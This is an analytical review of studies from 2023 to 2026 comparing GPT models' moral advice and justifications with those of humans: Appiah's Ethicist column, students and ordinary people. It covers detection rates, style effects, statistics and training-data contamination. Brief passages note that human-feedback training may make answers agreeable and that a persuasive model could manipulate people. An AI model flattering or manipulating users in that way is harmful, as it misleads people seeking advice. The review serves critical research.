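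The timings give him some support. Prolific participants who chose between replies spent a median of 29 minutes on about ten letters, or just under three minutes each. In that time they had to read the letter and two replies that together ran to about 650 words, which left little time to reflect. But Marcus's argument doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better, since a reader might also dislike an answer because it is wrong.

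Terwiesch and Meincke also worried that average ratings put controversial advice at a disadvantage. If everyone gives one reply a 5, while half the raters give another a 7 and the rest give it a 1, the first has the higher average, 5 against 4. Yet the second may change somebody's life. They noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback, which probably made its answers more agreeable and less likely to offend. Asking people which answer they like therefore tests the model on something close to what OpenAI trained it to do.

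In 2026 Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah had replied by email after the study and attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. Terwiesch agreed, and said he had stopped reading Appiah's column because knowing he might as well ask ChatGPT had taken the fun out of it.

### What seventeen experts can and cannot show

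Terwiesch and Meincke recruited a panel of four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics, ten of them from outside the United States to reduce the chance that they read the column. Experts who think about ethics for a living should be better than casual readers at recognising a good answer, and Meincke described the panel to the magazine as "probably the gold standard". Each member received $250, either personally or for a charity. Seventeen responded, of whom six scored single replies. The other eleven each made ten choices between pairs, which produced the 55.5% figure.

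The mixed model gives a wide range, 34% to 75%, because the 110 choices are clustered by expert and by letter. If they were independent, the range would be about 46% to 65%. Twenty independent choices, such as 20 experts judging one letter each, would give a range about as wide as the mixed model's.

The choices are therefore good evidence that experts of this kind do not overwhelmingly prefer Appiah. If a typical expert chose him 90% of the time, this result would be very unlikely. But the range still includes a typical expert choosing Appiah two times out of three, or GPT-4 three times out of four. The experts' scores do not settle the matter, because six people gave only 60 of them. If about half went to each writer, the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.7 points either way, nearly three times the advantage for Appiah that the combined data rule out.

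Meincke and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their work "established" that experts judge a language model's advice to be as valuable as a human expert's, but the panel is too small to establish this. It is also not a random sample, since Terwiesch and Meincke found its members mainly through their own contacts and admit that this left out other religions and experts who are not academics. They doubted that a different panel would have reached a fundamentally different result but had no data to test this.

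The study did not measure whether the experts could recognise the AI's writing. Almost all of them said that guessing was hard, and some experts and students wrote that they had suspected AI. The researchers asked about ChatGPT use at the end of the survey, which may have prompted some of these suspicions.

A better study like this would need many more experts. Halving the width of the range generally takes four times as much data, so estimating the experts' preference to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 45 people choosing between pairs, and probably more than twenty letters.

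## The first moral Turing tests of language models, 2024

The researchers who compared ChatGPT with advice columnists mainly asked whose advice people preferred. In 2024 two other groups also tested whether people could tell a language model's moral answers from a human's, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed in 2000. Both groups used short justifications of moral judgments instead of advice. Aharoni and colleagues, most of them at Georgia State University, published their results in April. Garcia and colleagues, who work in Geneva, New York and Paris, released a preprint in October and published their paper in PLOS One in August 2026.

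### Ten transgressions, each with two explanations

Aharoni had earlier studied whether psychopathic offenders can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He and his colleagues took ten scenarios from that line of research, five of each kind. The moral transgressions included holding up a passer-by, hitting a pizza delivery boy and shooting a dog. Most people think such acts are wrong whatever the authorities say. The conventional transgressions included someone eating with their fingers in a restaurant and a man wearing a skirt to the office. These harm nobody directly, and those who object do so because of custom.

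Two trained raters picked the best of the students' answers. They checked that each answer was at least 150 characters long, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also scored its quality and how far they agreed with it. The ten they chose averaged 324 characters, or two or three sentences. GPT-4's first attempts were much longer, so the researchers limited it to 600 characters. They did not shorten its answers further because they wanted to keep its natural manner. GPT-4's final answers averaged 405 characters, a quarter more than the students'. The researchers corrected the grammar of both sets, removed phrases such as "In my opinion", and varied the line spacing to make the difference in length less obvious.

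In the robbery scenario, the student wrote that the act was wrong because the robber hurt an innocent man. The student added that the robber had greatly affected his victim whether or not he fired, and had meant from the start to take a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 also called the act wrong, because the man threatened the victim's life, which violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and because spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. The reasons are nearly the same, though the student appeals to sympathy for the victim and GPT-4 uses the language of rights. Readers who prefer one text may mostly be responding to its wording.

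The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish and 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, such as naming the colours of the American flag. That left 286, though the abstract gives 299, the number who finished.

Participants compared the passages in each pair on ten questions, so each made a hundred comparisons. They then guessed who had written the passages, choosing from high-school students, undergraduates, graduate students in philosophy and "some other source", which they could specify. More than half (153) chose undergraduates, and only seven named a computer. The researchers had left computers off the list to avoid suggesting the idea. Some participants who half suspected a computer may therefore have picked a listed answer, but most of the ratings were probably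 blind.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair. Participants saw the same ten pairs again in a new order, picked the passage they thought was the chatbot's, rated their confidence and explained their choice.

### How far people preferred the computer's answers

On the scale from −10 (always the computer) to +10 (always the student), the average agreement score was −2.10, so participants sided with the computer in about two more pairs than with the student. Someone who chose the computer five times, the student three times, and neither twice would score −2.

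The last column of this table turns the averages into percentages by splitting every "no preference" equally between the two sides.

| Quality | Average total | Equivalent share for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 | 64.8% |
| Rational | −2.40 | 62.0% |
| Participant agreed with it more | −2.10 | 60.5% |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 | 57.7% |
| Virtuous | −1.17 | 55.9% |
| Fair | −1.12 | 55.6% |
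| Written by a better person | −1.08 | 55.4% |
| Compassionate | 0.01 | 50.0% |

GPT-4's lead was larger on intelligence and rationality than on virtue or fairness. Its lead over these students was smaller than ChatGPT's lead over professional columnists in Howe and colleagues' second survey, in which 73% of participants thought ChatGPT's reply was better. Explanations of why armed robbery is wrong have less room to differ than advice to a stranger about a relationship, so the smaller lead does not mean that students write better than columnists.

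Aharoni and colleagues nevertheless report a large effect, r = 0.64, for the average of all ten questions. They calculated it from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by how far they leaned in either direction and compares the ranks of those who leaned towards the computer with the ranks of those who leaned towards the students. The test gives a statistic z, and

r = z / √(number of participants) = 10.88 / √286 = 0.64

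If every participant had preferred the computer in just one more pair than they preferred the student, r would be 1, its maximum, even though each person's preference would be slight. An r of 0.64 therefore means that most participants leaned the same way, but not that they leaned far. The median of the averaged totals was only −1.40. If the agreement scores roughly followed a bell curve, about seven in ten participants agreed with the computer more often than with the students, and about two in ten agreed with the students more often.

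Participants saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The result for bias would have been significant in a single test (p = 0.046), but the researchers ran ten tests and required p < 0.005 to avoid false positives. In Howe and colleagues' surveys, by contrast, most people found ChatGPT more empathetic than the columnists. This may be because explaining why a robbery is wrong, unlike giving advice, doesn't involve comforting a troubled reader.

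Participants rated GPT-4 highly for rationality but not for compassion, so Aharoni and colleagues compare it to a psychopath who, in a phrase from psychopathy research, knows "the words but not the music". The data don't fully support this comparison, because GPT-4 tied with the students on compassion, and the same standard would liken the students to psychopaths too.

The preference for GPT-4 was larger for moral transgressions than for conventional ones, with medians of −0.90 and −0.40 on a scale from −5 to +5 (the article prints −90 and −40, which are impossible on that scale). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 justified its moral judgments more impartially and with more nuance. Alternatively, people might disagree about whether a man may wear a skirt to the office, and so judge a text on that subject more by its conclusion than by its reasoning. With only five scenarios of each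 kind, one or two weak student texts could also have produced the gap.

GPT-4 met the standard of the comparative moral Turing test. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may therefore accept harmful moral advice from chatbots uncritically. They did not test whether anyone would follow such advice, and participants did not seem eager to ask chatbots for moral advice, rating their willingness to do so at 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

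### Whether quality gave the computer away

Aharoni and colleagues predicted that participants could not tell which passages were the computer's, but 80.1% of participants identified the computer in more than half of the pairs. If everyone had guessed at random, about 38% would have done so. Accuracy averaged 71%, ranging from 58% for the passages about setting a fire to 82% for those about trying on a shirt in a shop. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reports that participants could distinguish the computer's answers in about 80% of cases, but that figure is the share of participants who were right in more than half of the pairs.

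GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary moral Turing test but passed the comparative one. Allen, Varner and Zinser had predicted that a machine might fail by doing better than the human, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that this may have happened. Aharoni was more definite in the interview with Dolan, saying that "people could recognize the AI because it was too good".

The study's results give this explanation little support. If the quality of the computer's answers had revealed their source, participants should have recognised them more often in the scenarios where they preferred them more. They preferred them more for the moral transgressions, but recognised them slightly less often there (70% correct, against 73% for the conventional transgressions). This is weak evidence, since it compares only two groups of five scenarios. A better test would compare preference and detection in each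 scenario, but the article doesn't give preferences for individual scenarios, only detection rates.

Participants would also have needed to expect a computer to write better moral answers than a person, and most did not seem to. They rated the chance that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 out of 5, below the midpoint. Someone with that view who noticed that one passage was morally better would have reason to attribute it to the human. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the perceived superiority may have been implicit in how participants rated the texts, without being part of their general opinion of machines. But it is not clear how participants could have identified the computer's text using an opinion they did not hold about machines.

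Style is a simpler explanation. When asked how the two kinds of text differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, against 48% for rationality and 40% for clarity. GPT-4's answers were also much more uniform in length, ranging from 331 to 467 characters, while the students' ranged from 192 to 560. A participant who had read all ten pairs twice could have noticed this. However, participants gave their explanations after the reveal, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

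A narrower version of Aharoni's suggestion is more plausible, namely that people expect a computer to sound more rational and less emotional than a person. In their written comments, 68% of participants noted this difference at least once. The study cannot show whether GPT-4's answers sounded more rational because of their arguments or because of their formal, impersonal style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, proposes that style also explains why participants preferred GPT-4's answers.

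How easily people recognise a model's text also depends on the human text they compare it with. Participants in Howe and colleagues' surveys did no better than chance, but they saw only one pair of texts, and a professional writer had written the human one. Aharoni told Dolan that he would like to repeat his test with professors of philosophy.

### Sixty dilemmas and two older models

Garcia and colleagues used many more texts. They took sixty scenarios that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2004. Some were non-moral, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait for a promotion. The rest were moral dilemmas, often about whether to harm one person to save several. In the "impersonal" dilemmas the harm is indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the "personal" ones the harm is direct, as when someone pushes a man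 off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Thirty people, most of them British, answered all sixty questions with a yes or no and a justification. The researchers also put each question thirty times to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Removing answers without a clear yes or no left 3,542 texts in the set that included the older model's answers and 3,420 in the set that included the newer model's. The researchers divided each set among 76 or 77 new participants, who each judged 45 or 46 texts, so only one person judged each text.

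This design has an advantage over Aharoni and colleagues' ten pairs, because a few dull human answers cannot determine the result. But the human texts were less carefully written. They came from ordinary people typing sixty justifications in one sitting, and nobody selected the best ones or corrected their spelling.

Participants earned five cents for each source they identified correctly. They were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study also averaged 71%, but their task was easier because they could compare a human text with a computer's. By the standard formula in the psychology of detection, someone who can pick the right text in 71% of pairs would identify single texts correctly about 65% of the time.

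Although more advanced, the newer model was easier to recognise. It often began by repeating the question ("it is not appropriate to…") and then explained the obvious at length. In one scenario, helping an injured man by the roadside would ruin a car's leather seats. The model justified helping him by writing that human life matters more than possessions, that the driver had a moral responsibility, and that cleaning the car would be inconvenient but worth it.

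Participants tended to think a human had written a text if it was short, contained typing errors or used the first person. To test how much they relied on these cues, the researchers told text-davinci-003 to rewrite each of the older model's justifications in simple language and fewer than 120 characters, make occasional spelling mistakes and imitate three human examples. It made too many spelling mistakes, so the researchers corrected some. A new group of 77 participants then judged the disguised texts alongside the human ones. Detection fell for all three kinds of scenario, and for personal dilemmas it dropped below 60%, though it stayed above chance. Participants still treated typing errors as a sign of a human writer, even though the machine's texts now contained about as many as the human ones.

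This is better evidence about detection than Aharoni and colleagues' questionnaire, because the researchers changed the style and observed the effect. It suggests that people relied heavily on style to identify the machine. It is weaker evidence about quality, because shortening a text to 120 characters also removes some of its reasoning.

### Agreement by true source

Across all scenarios, participants did not, on average, agree more with the human texts than with the models'. They agreed more with the human texts on non-moral questions and more with the models' on personal dilemmas. Their agreement did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas. The difference on personal dilemmas was significant for the newer model (d = 0.67) but not for the older one (d = 0.31).

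Garcia and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard dilemma may value the models' more deliberate reasoning. But the study's agreement score combines agreement with the justification and agreement with the yes-or-no answer, and the newer model was less willing than the human writers to sacrifice someone in personal dilemmas. Most people are also reluctant to do so, so the model's answers could have raised its score even if its reasoning did not.

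If 80% of people refuse to push the man off the bridge and the model always refuses, a randomly chosen rater will agree with the model 80% of the time. The rater will agree with a randomly chosen human writer only when both refuse (0.8 × 0.8) or both would push (0.2 × 0.2), which adds up to 68%. The model's agreement rate is 12 points higher because it always gives the majority answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not classify responses by the moral position taken, which makes such effects hard to separate.

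When participants read the disguised texts, they no longer agreed more with the machine on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people's acceptance of a moral judgment probably depends on how well it is written. However, the disguised texts were versions of the older model's answers, which had no significant advantage even before they were disguised. The test that detected a change compared all three sets of texts at once, including the newer model's undisguised ones. Much of the difference may therefore be between the two models rather than between plain and disguised versions of the same answers.

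### Agreement by believed authorship

The researchers also sorted the same answers by who each participant thought had written the text. Participants agreed more with texts they attributed to humans. This was true of all three kinds of scenario when the results for the two models were combined (d between 0.31 and 0.67).

On personal dilemmas, then, participants agreed more with texts that came from machines and also more with texts they thought came from humans. These invented figures for 100 texts show how both can be true:

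| True source | Rater's guess | Texts | Rater agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Machine | 30 | 18 |
| Model | Human | 20 | 18 |
| Human | Machine | 20 | 9 |
| Human | Human | 30 | 21 |

Raters agree with more of the model's texts (36 of 50, or 72%) than the humans' (30 of 50, or 60%), but they are more inclined to attribute a text to a human when they agree with it. They agree with 39 of the 50 texts they attribute to a human (78%) and 27 of the 50 they attribute to a machine (54%).

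Garcia and colleagues treat this combination as one of their main findings, but it is clear only when they pool the results for the two models, each of which had its own group of participants. Participants who saw the newer model's texts agreed significantly more with the machine, but who they believed had written a text made no significant difference. In the older model's group, believed authorship made a significant difference, but participants did not agree significantly more with the machine.

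The researchers attribute the link between belief and agreement to an anti-AI bias, meaning that people mark a text down because they think a machine wrote it. Their experiment cannot show this, because they did not control what participants believed. Each participant read a text, guessed its source and said whether they agreed with it. Participants may have judged a text more harshly because they thought a machine wrote it, but they may also have decided that a machine wrote it because they found its argument cold or foolish. The second process would produce the same correlation even if participants judged every argument on its merits. Paying participants for correct guesses does not rule it out, since someone who believes that machines argue badly has reason to treat a bad argument as a clue.

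Garcia and colleagues sometimes describe raters' agreement with a justification as shaping their belief about who wrote it. They write that participants tended to "deny them [machines] authorship" of good justifications, and suggest that people find it uncomfortable to prefer a machine's judgment. The correlation between belief and agreement persisted when the researchers disguised the texts, but this would fit influence in either direction. To test whether belief changes agreement, researchers have to randomly assign what each rater is told about the source, as later experiments on disclosure did.

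### What the abstract and the text report about linguistic cues

Garcia and colleagues write in their abstract that cues such as response length, typing errors, first-person pronouns and words about costs and benefits "influenced both detection and agreement". The body of the paper supports this only for words about costs and benefits. The other three affected whether participants thought a text was human, but had no detectable effect on whether participants agreed with it, except for first-person pronouns in the disguised set. Garcia and colleagues write in their discussion that these three features had "no detectable impact on agreement".

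If believing that a human wrote a text makes people agree with it, anything that makes a text look human should raise agreement a little. First-person pronouns made texts look much more human but did not detectably raise agreement in the two original sets. This counts somewhat against the idea that belief drives agreement, but the expected effect is small. If writing "I" made raters 25 percentage points more likely to think a text human, and that belief made them 15 points more likely to agree, agreement would rise by less than 4 points (0.25 × 0.15), which a study of this size could easily miss. Longer texts might also look less human but argue better, so that the two effects on agreement cancel out.

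To study the words about costs and benefits, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a text's words who wrote it, who the rater thought wrote it and whether the rater agreed with it. They then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. In the disguised set, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" also predicted that raters would suspect a machine had written the text. The abstract suggests that participants may have disagreed with cost-benefit reasoning because they expected it from AI. Yet the models were no more likely than the human writers to endorse sacrificing one person for several.

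A simpler explanation is that these words depend more on the dilemma than on the argument. A justification is likely to mention saving lives when the dilemma is whether to kill someone to save others, and people disagree more about such dilemmas than about when to buy a computer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare texts that address the same dilemma and reach the same judgment, some with these words and some without.

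## GPT models against ordinary Americans and The Ethicist, 2024 to 2025

Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4 with students, and Terwiesch and Meincke compared it with Appiah. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT models first with ordinary Americans and then with Appiah. Danica Dillion was a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Her adviser and co-author, Kurt Gray, had earlier worked with Bigman on people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. Their co-authors Debanjan Mondal and Niket Tandon worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The team posted a preprint in spring 2024, and Scientific Reports published the paper in February 2025.

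### Explanations by ordinary Americans

The first experiment compared a representative sample of Americans' explanations of their moral judgments with those of GPT-3.5-turbo, which had powered the original ChatGPT and was already weaker than GPT-4. According to The Decoder's article on the preprint, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the human ones, and agreed with its judgments slightly more often.

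Psychologists usually call a Cohen's d of 0.2 small. If the lead was about that size and scores followed a bell curve, about 42% of the human explanations would have scored above the model's average. A representative sample also includes people who dislike writing and people who want to finish a survey quickly. The result is therefore evidence that raters found GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgments a little better than those a typical American gives in a survey. As in Garcia and colleagues' study, raters may have agreed more with the model partly because of its verdicts rather than its explanations.

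Meincke and colleagues describe this experiment as showing that people preferred GPT-4o's ethical advice to that of a representative sample. Their description merges two experiments, one that compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's and another that compared the older model's advice with that of ordinary Americans.

### Fifty letters to *The Ethicist*

In their second experiment, Dillion and her co-authors compared Appiah's advice on fifty dilemmas from *The Ethicist* with advice from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Nine hundred Americans rated the advice without being told that a machine had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder, the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

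Scientific American's later essay *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* states that people found the models' answers "even nuanced" compared with Appiah's. This is probably a mistake, because the preprint does not list nuance among the qualities on which GPT-4o led. Scientific American had quoted that list in its earlier news article.

The exception for nuance is weak evidence that the raters judged each quality separately. People who like a text often give it high marks for everything, and if the raters had done only that, GPT-4o should have led on nuance too. They may have noticed that Appiah, a philosopher, draws finer distinctions than the model does. The evidence is weak because two nearly equal gaps can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

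Fifty letters are a better sample than the twenty in the Wharton pilot. If the gap in ratings between GPT and The Ethicist varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of half a point, twenty letters can estimate the average gap only to within about 0.23 points, even with unlimited raters, while fifty can estimate it to within 0.14. The larger study could therefore detect a lead that the smaller one would miss. This may be one reason Dillion's team found a difference on most qualities and the Wharton team found none in its usefulness scores. The two teams also used different models and asked different questions.

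Lay readers gave the ratings of "correct", and they could judge a recommendation only against their own view of what the letter writer should do. For example, readers will disagree about whether it is correct to tell a wife about her husband's affair if some think she ought to know and others think outsiders should stay out of marriages.

Dillion and her colleagues also found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead but not all of it, according to The Decoder. The part linked to moral language is hard to interpret, because a count of moral words can't separate stronger wording from wording that identifies the moral issue. For example, an adviser who writes "betrayal" rather than "what happened" has chosen a stronger word and also named what makes the case a moral one.

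Participants in both experiments often identified the texts written by the models. The researchers concluded that the models passed the comparative moral Turing test but did not pass as human. Aharoni and colleagues had found the same two results with GPT-4 and undergraduates. The results are more surprising here because Appiah is a professional writer, so readers could not recognize his texts by clumsy writing.

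All the raters lived in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that people elsewhere might judge the advice differently. Scientific American quotes them as saying that language models in earlier studies were "less morally aligned with non-Western populations". If GPT-4o's advice leaned towards American moral opinion, American raters would have rated it more highly as a result. Non-Western raters might have given it lower ratings, though they might also have rated Appiah lower, since he was writing for an American newspaper.

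### From "outperforms" to "rivals"

*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* had a bolder title as a preprint, which Meincke and colleagues still cite: *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. According to the preprint, language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

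Either verb could describe a lead on four qualities and a near-tie on a fifth. The added word "perceived" matters more. The old title was about the guidance itself, but the experiments tested only what laypeople thought of it. The new title is limited to those opinions. It also fits better with Gray's earlier research on how people see machines.

News coverage had already spread a stronger claim than the study supports. The Decoder reported in its headline that GPT-4o outperformed "human experts" in "moral reasoning", although the study included only one expert and measured readers' opinions of finished advice. Good advice does not guarantee good reasoning, because a model could reach a sensible recommendation by poor reasoning, or write down sensible reasons that played little part in producing it.

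### Whether GPT-4o had already seen the columns

Meincke and colleagues caution that data contamination may have affected the comparison with Appiah. Data contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes the test material, which may let the model do well without the ability being tested. They point out that GPT-4o's training data ended too late to exclude all the columns in the sample.

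OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) supports them on the date. It says the data used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, ended in October 2023, and it lists web crawls among the sources. *The Ethicist* published twenty letters between May and August 2023, a little more than one a week. At that rate, roughly 35 letters would have appeared between the end of October 2023 and the posting of the preprint the following spring. Even if Dillion and her colleagues used all of them, a dozen or more of their fifty dilemmas must have been older than the cutoff.

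A column published before the cutoff was not necessarily in the training data. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that it had trained on the newspaper's articles, and submitted a hundred that it said GPT-4 had memorised. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on these articles. By May 2024 GPT-4 no longer reproduced them word for word, probably because OpenAI had trained it further or filtered its output. The researchers therefore also tested whether it could supply words that are hard to guess from the surrounding text, since a model that has never seen an article should rarely get them right. For comparison, they used a hundred CNN articles published after the model's cutoff. With GPT-4, this method worked much better than asking for whole passages and raised fewer false alarms.

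These results make it likely that some *Times* articles were in GPT-4's training data. They concern GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, and they don't show that the articles included advice columns.

If GPT-4o's training data included a column, the letter alone would have helped little, since the experiment gave the model the letter anyway. Appiah's reply would have been more useful, because the model could rephrase his best points. Readers' comments, if the data included them, might have been more useful still, since readers often explain what they disliked about his answer.

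A model that repeated Appiah's advice would score about as well as he did for correctness. To score higher, it would have to add something, such as a warmer tone or a consideration he had missed. Contamination alone would therefore explain a tie better than a win.

It also can't explain the comparison with ordinary Americans, at least not in the same way. The participants wrote their explanations for the study, so GPT-3.5-turbo could not have learned from them, though its training data might have included similar moral scenarios.

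The Wharton experiments are better evidence that a model can match Appiah without having seen his answers, because OpenAI had trained that version of GPT-4 before he wrote them. In the larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked laypeople who did not know the sources to score both replies as well as choose between them. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24, d = 0.07). A model can therefore roughly equal Appiah without contamination. Contamination may still have added to GPT-4o's lead, but comparing the two studies can't settle this because they differed in model, letters and questions. GPT-4 had also probably learned from Appiah's earlier columns, so using new letters does not rule out every benefit from training.

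Splitting the fifty letters at October 2023 to see whether GPT-4o did better on the older ones would probably be inconclusive. If the letters divided evenly, and the gap between the writers again varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 0.28 points. A benefit from contamination could be as large as GPT-4's whole lead in the Wharton experiment and still go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 400 letters. Testing a model only on letters that appeared after its training data ended, as the Wharton team did, is simpler.

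*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to moral scenarios from several models, including GPT-4o, with those of ordinary people. The first experiment used twelve scenarios from published collections, which may have been in the models' training data. Raters saw the answers in pairs and judged, among other things, which better identified the morally important features. On that question, GPT-4o beat the human answer an estimated 58% of the time (log odds of 0.33), and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 53%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with twelve scenarios from an unpublished database. GPT-4o no longer differed significantly from the human writers, and Claude's share fell to about 41%.

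One would expect this if the models had relied on familiar material, but the new scenarios were also harder. Kilov and colleagues had removed morally loaded words from them and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant ones, to test whether models can identify what matters without help. The models may have done worse because the scenarios were new, because they were written this way, or both. A third set of scenarios, new but written in the usual style, would have separated the two effects.

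Contamination hardly affects the claim that readers liked GPT-4o's advice slightly better than Appiah's, since they were judging the text in front of them. It matters a great deal for the claim that the model has moral expertise, because people mostly need advice about problems that no columnist has answered.

### Reactions to the comparisons with Appiah

Scientific American asked several people about the Wharton and North Carolina studies before either had passed peer review. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, was the most enthusiastic. He argued that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, whereas a language model "basically knows the Internet", and he called the models' moral reasoning "way better" than an average human's. The experiment with ordinary Americans comes closest to testing this claim, and the differences it found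 were too small to support "way better", though it used a weak model and a newer one might have done better.

Gary Marcus doubted that quick online ratings reveal much about Appiah's advice. His more basic objection was that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right and wrong answers. If so, it is unclear what the raters were reporting when they called GPT-4o's advice more correct. But the objection also weakens his own defence of Appiah, because anyone who holds that Appiah's considered answer is more reliable than the crowd's must think that some answers are better than others, and must have a way to tell.

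Dillion spoke about how fast things were developing and how fast people were adapting, but the article includes no reply to Marcus from her or her co-authors. Terwiesch conceded something close to Marcus's point, that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. He added that a system able to charm and manipulate people would be open to abuse. He and his co-authors had written that they did not mean to put Appiah out of work and hoped AI would give everyone immediate access to good ethical advice. Appiah did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, though he later emailed Terwiesch about the Wharton study.

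The essay warning readers against moral advice from ChatGPT also argues that people are more likely to follow advisers they perceive as expert, even though that perception may be wrong. Moral claims also feel more like facts than opinions, so advice with a lot of moral justification can seem especially compelling. That would fit the finding that GPT-4o used more moral language than Appiah, although nobody has shown that the language caused GPT-4o's higher ratings.

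Some of the essay's evidence also counts against relying on experts. In one series of experiments, people learning a word-search game did no better with advice from top scorers than with advice from low scorers, perhaps because skilled players often don't know how they do it. By analogy, a distinguished moral philosopher may not be an unusually good adviser, and outscoring him may be less impressive than it sounds. The analogy is loose, because Appiah's skill is largely in explaining his reasons.

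The essay raises two further problems that ratings of single replies cannot detect. First, a 2023 study found that language models gave inconsistent and sometimes contradictory moral advice when the wording of the question changed, so one good reply does not guarantee another. Second, people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction. Dillion's raters were reading about strangers' problems and had no such need, so their scores are little evidence of whether GPT-4o would have satisfied the people who wrote the letters.

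## How style, length and the choice of human texts affect the ratings

In the comparisons described so far, the model's text differed from the human's in several ways at once. For example, GPT-4's explanation of why a robbery is wrong gave slightly different reasons from the student's. It was also longer (58 words against 46), used longer words and linked its two points with "additionally". Raters who preferred it could have been responding to any of these differences. Researchers would have to vary one difference at a time to find out which ones matter, and few have tried.

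### The 2025 reply on style

Warren, Nichols, Petersen, Shalin and Almor replied to Aharoni and colleagues' test in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, published in November 2025 in Scientific Reports, where the test had also appeared. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, take the reply to suggest that specialised language and "advanced psycholinguistic features" incline people to see machines as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of wording, such as how rare or abstract the words are. In the robbery pair, GPT-4 and the student expressed similar thoughts, but GPT-4 used rarer and more abstract words. It wrote that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm", while the student wrote that the man wanted to "feed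 his addiction".

Readers may take an educated vocabulary as a sign that the writer is intelligent, and then assume that an intelligent writer is also fair and trustworthy. This would explain why GPT-4's lead over the students was largest on intelligence and rationality, but so would better reasoning in GPT-4's answers.

The ten pairs of texts alone cannot show that style causes the differences in ratings. GPT-4's texts were generally longer and more formal than the students' and used different arguments, so rare words could be correlated with high ratings without causing them. Language researchers can also measure dozens of features in a text, and among forty features with no real connection to the ratings, about two would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold.

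Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias published an answer alongside the reply. Liew and colleagues cite both the reply and the answer for the view that persuasive wording shapes people's impressions more than the quality of the reasoning does. If that is a fair reading of the answer, the two teams disagree less than the reply's title suggests. In any case, Aharoni and colleagues had already raised the problem in 2024, warning that style and content may be hard to separate if people use word choice to work out what a text means.

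### Whether style can be separated from reasons

A writer can correct a spelling mistake or replace "additionally" with "also" without changing the argument. Garcia and colleagues found that "additionally" was typical of the models' texts and that raters took it as a sign that a machine wrote them.

Other wording is part of the argument. GPT-4 wrote that the robber violated his victim's "personal autonomy". Removing that phrase would also remove the point that forcing someone to act against their will is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. The student's phrase "innocent man" also gives a reason, that the victim had done nothing to deserve it. Tone can also affect the meaning of advice. "You might consider telling her" is a weaker recommendation than "tell her", and an adviser who assures a grieving son that he did nothing wrong is both comforting him and making a moral judgment.

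The rewriting experiment by Garcia and colleagues shows how easily style and content can be confused. They told the model to keep "the same meaning and ideas" but also to avoid abstract concepts. Rights, duties and autonomy are abstract concepts, so the model could not always follow both instructions.

For personal dilemmas, the researchers also report Bayes factors comparing the hypothesis that raters agree equally with machine and human texts with the hypothesis that they agree more with one. The factor was 0.19 for the rewritten texts, meaning that the first hypothesis predicted the data about five times as well as the second. It was 0.72 for the same model's original texts, which hardly favours either hypothesis, so it is unclear whether rewriting removed any advantage.

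Aharoni and colleagues suggest avoiding writing style by having people and machines give their moral responses as illustrations. A drawing could show a frightened victim, but it probably could not show that a robbery violates a right.

### An experiment that would separate them

A more practical experiment would use a two-by-two design, with human reasons and the model's reasons each written in both styles. Existing studies have mostly tested only human reasons in human wording and the model's reasons in the model's wording.

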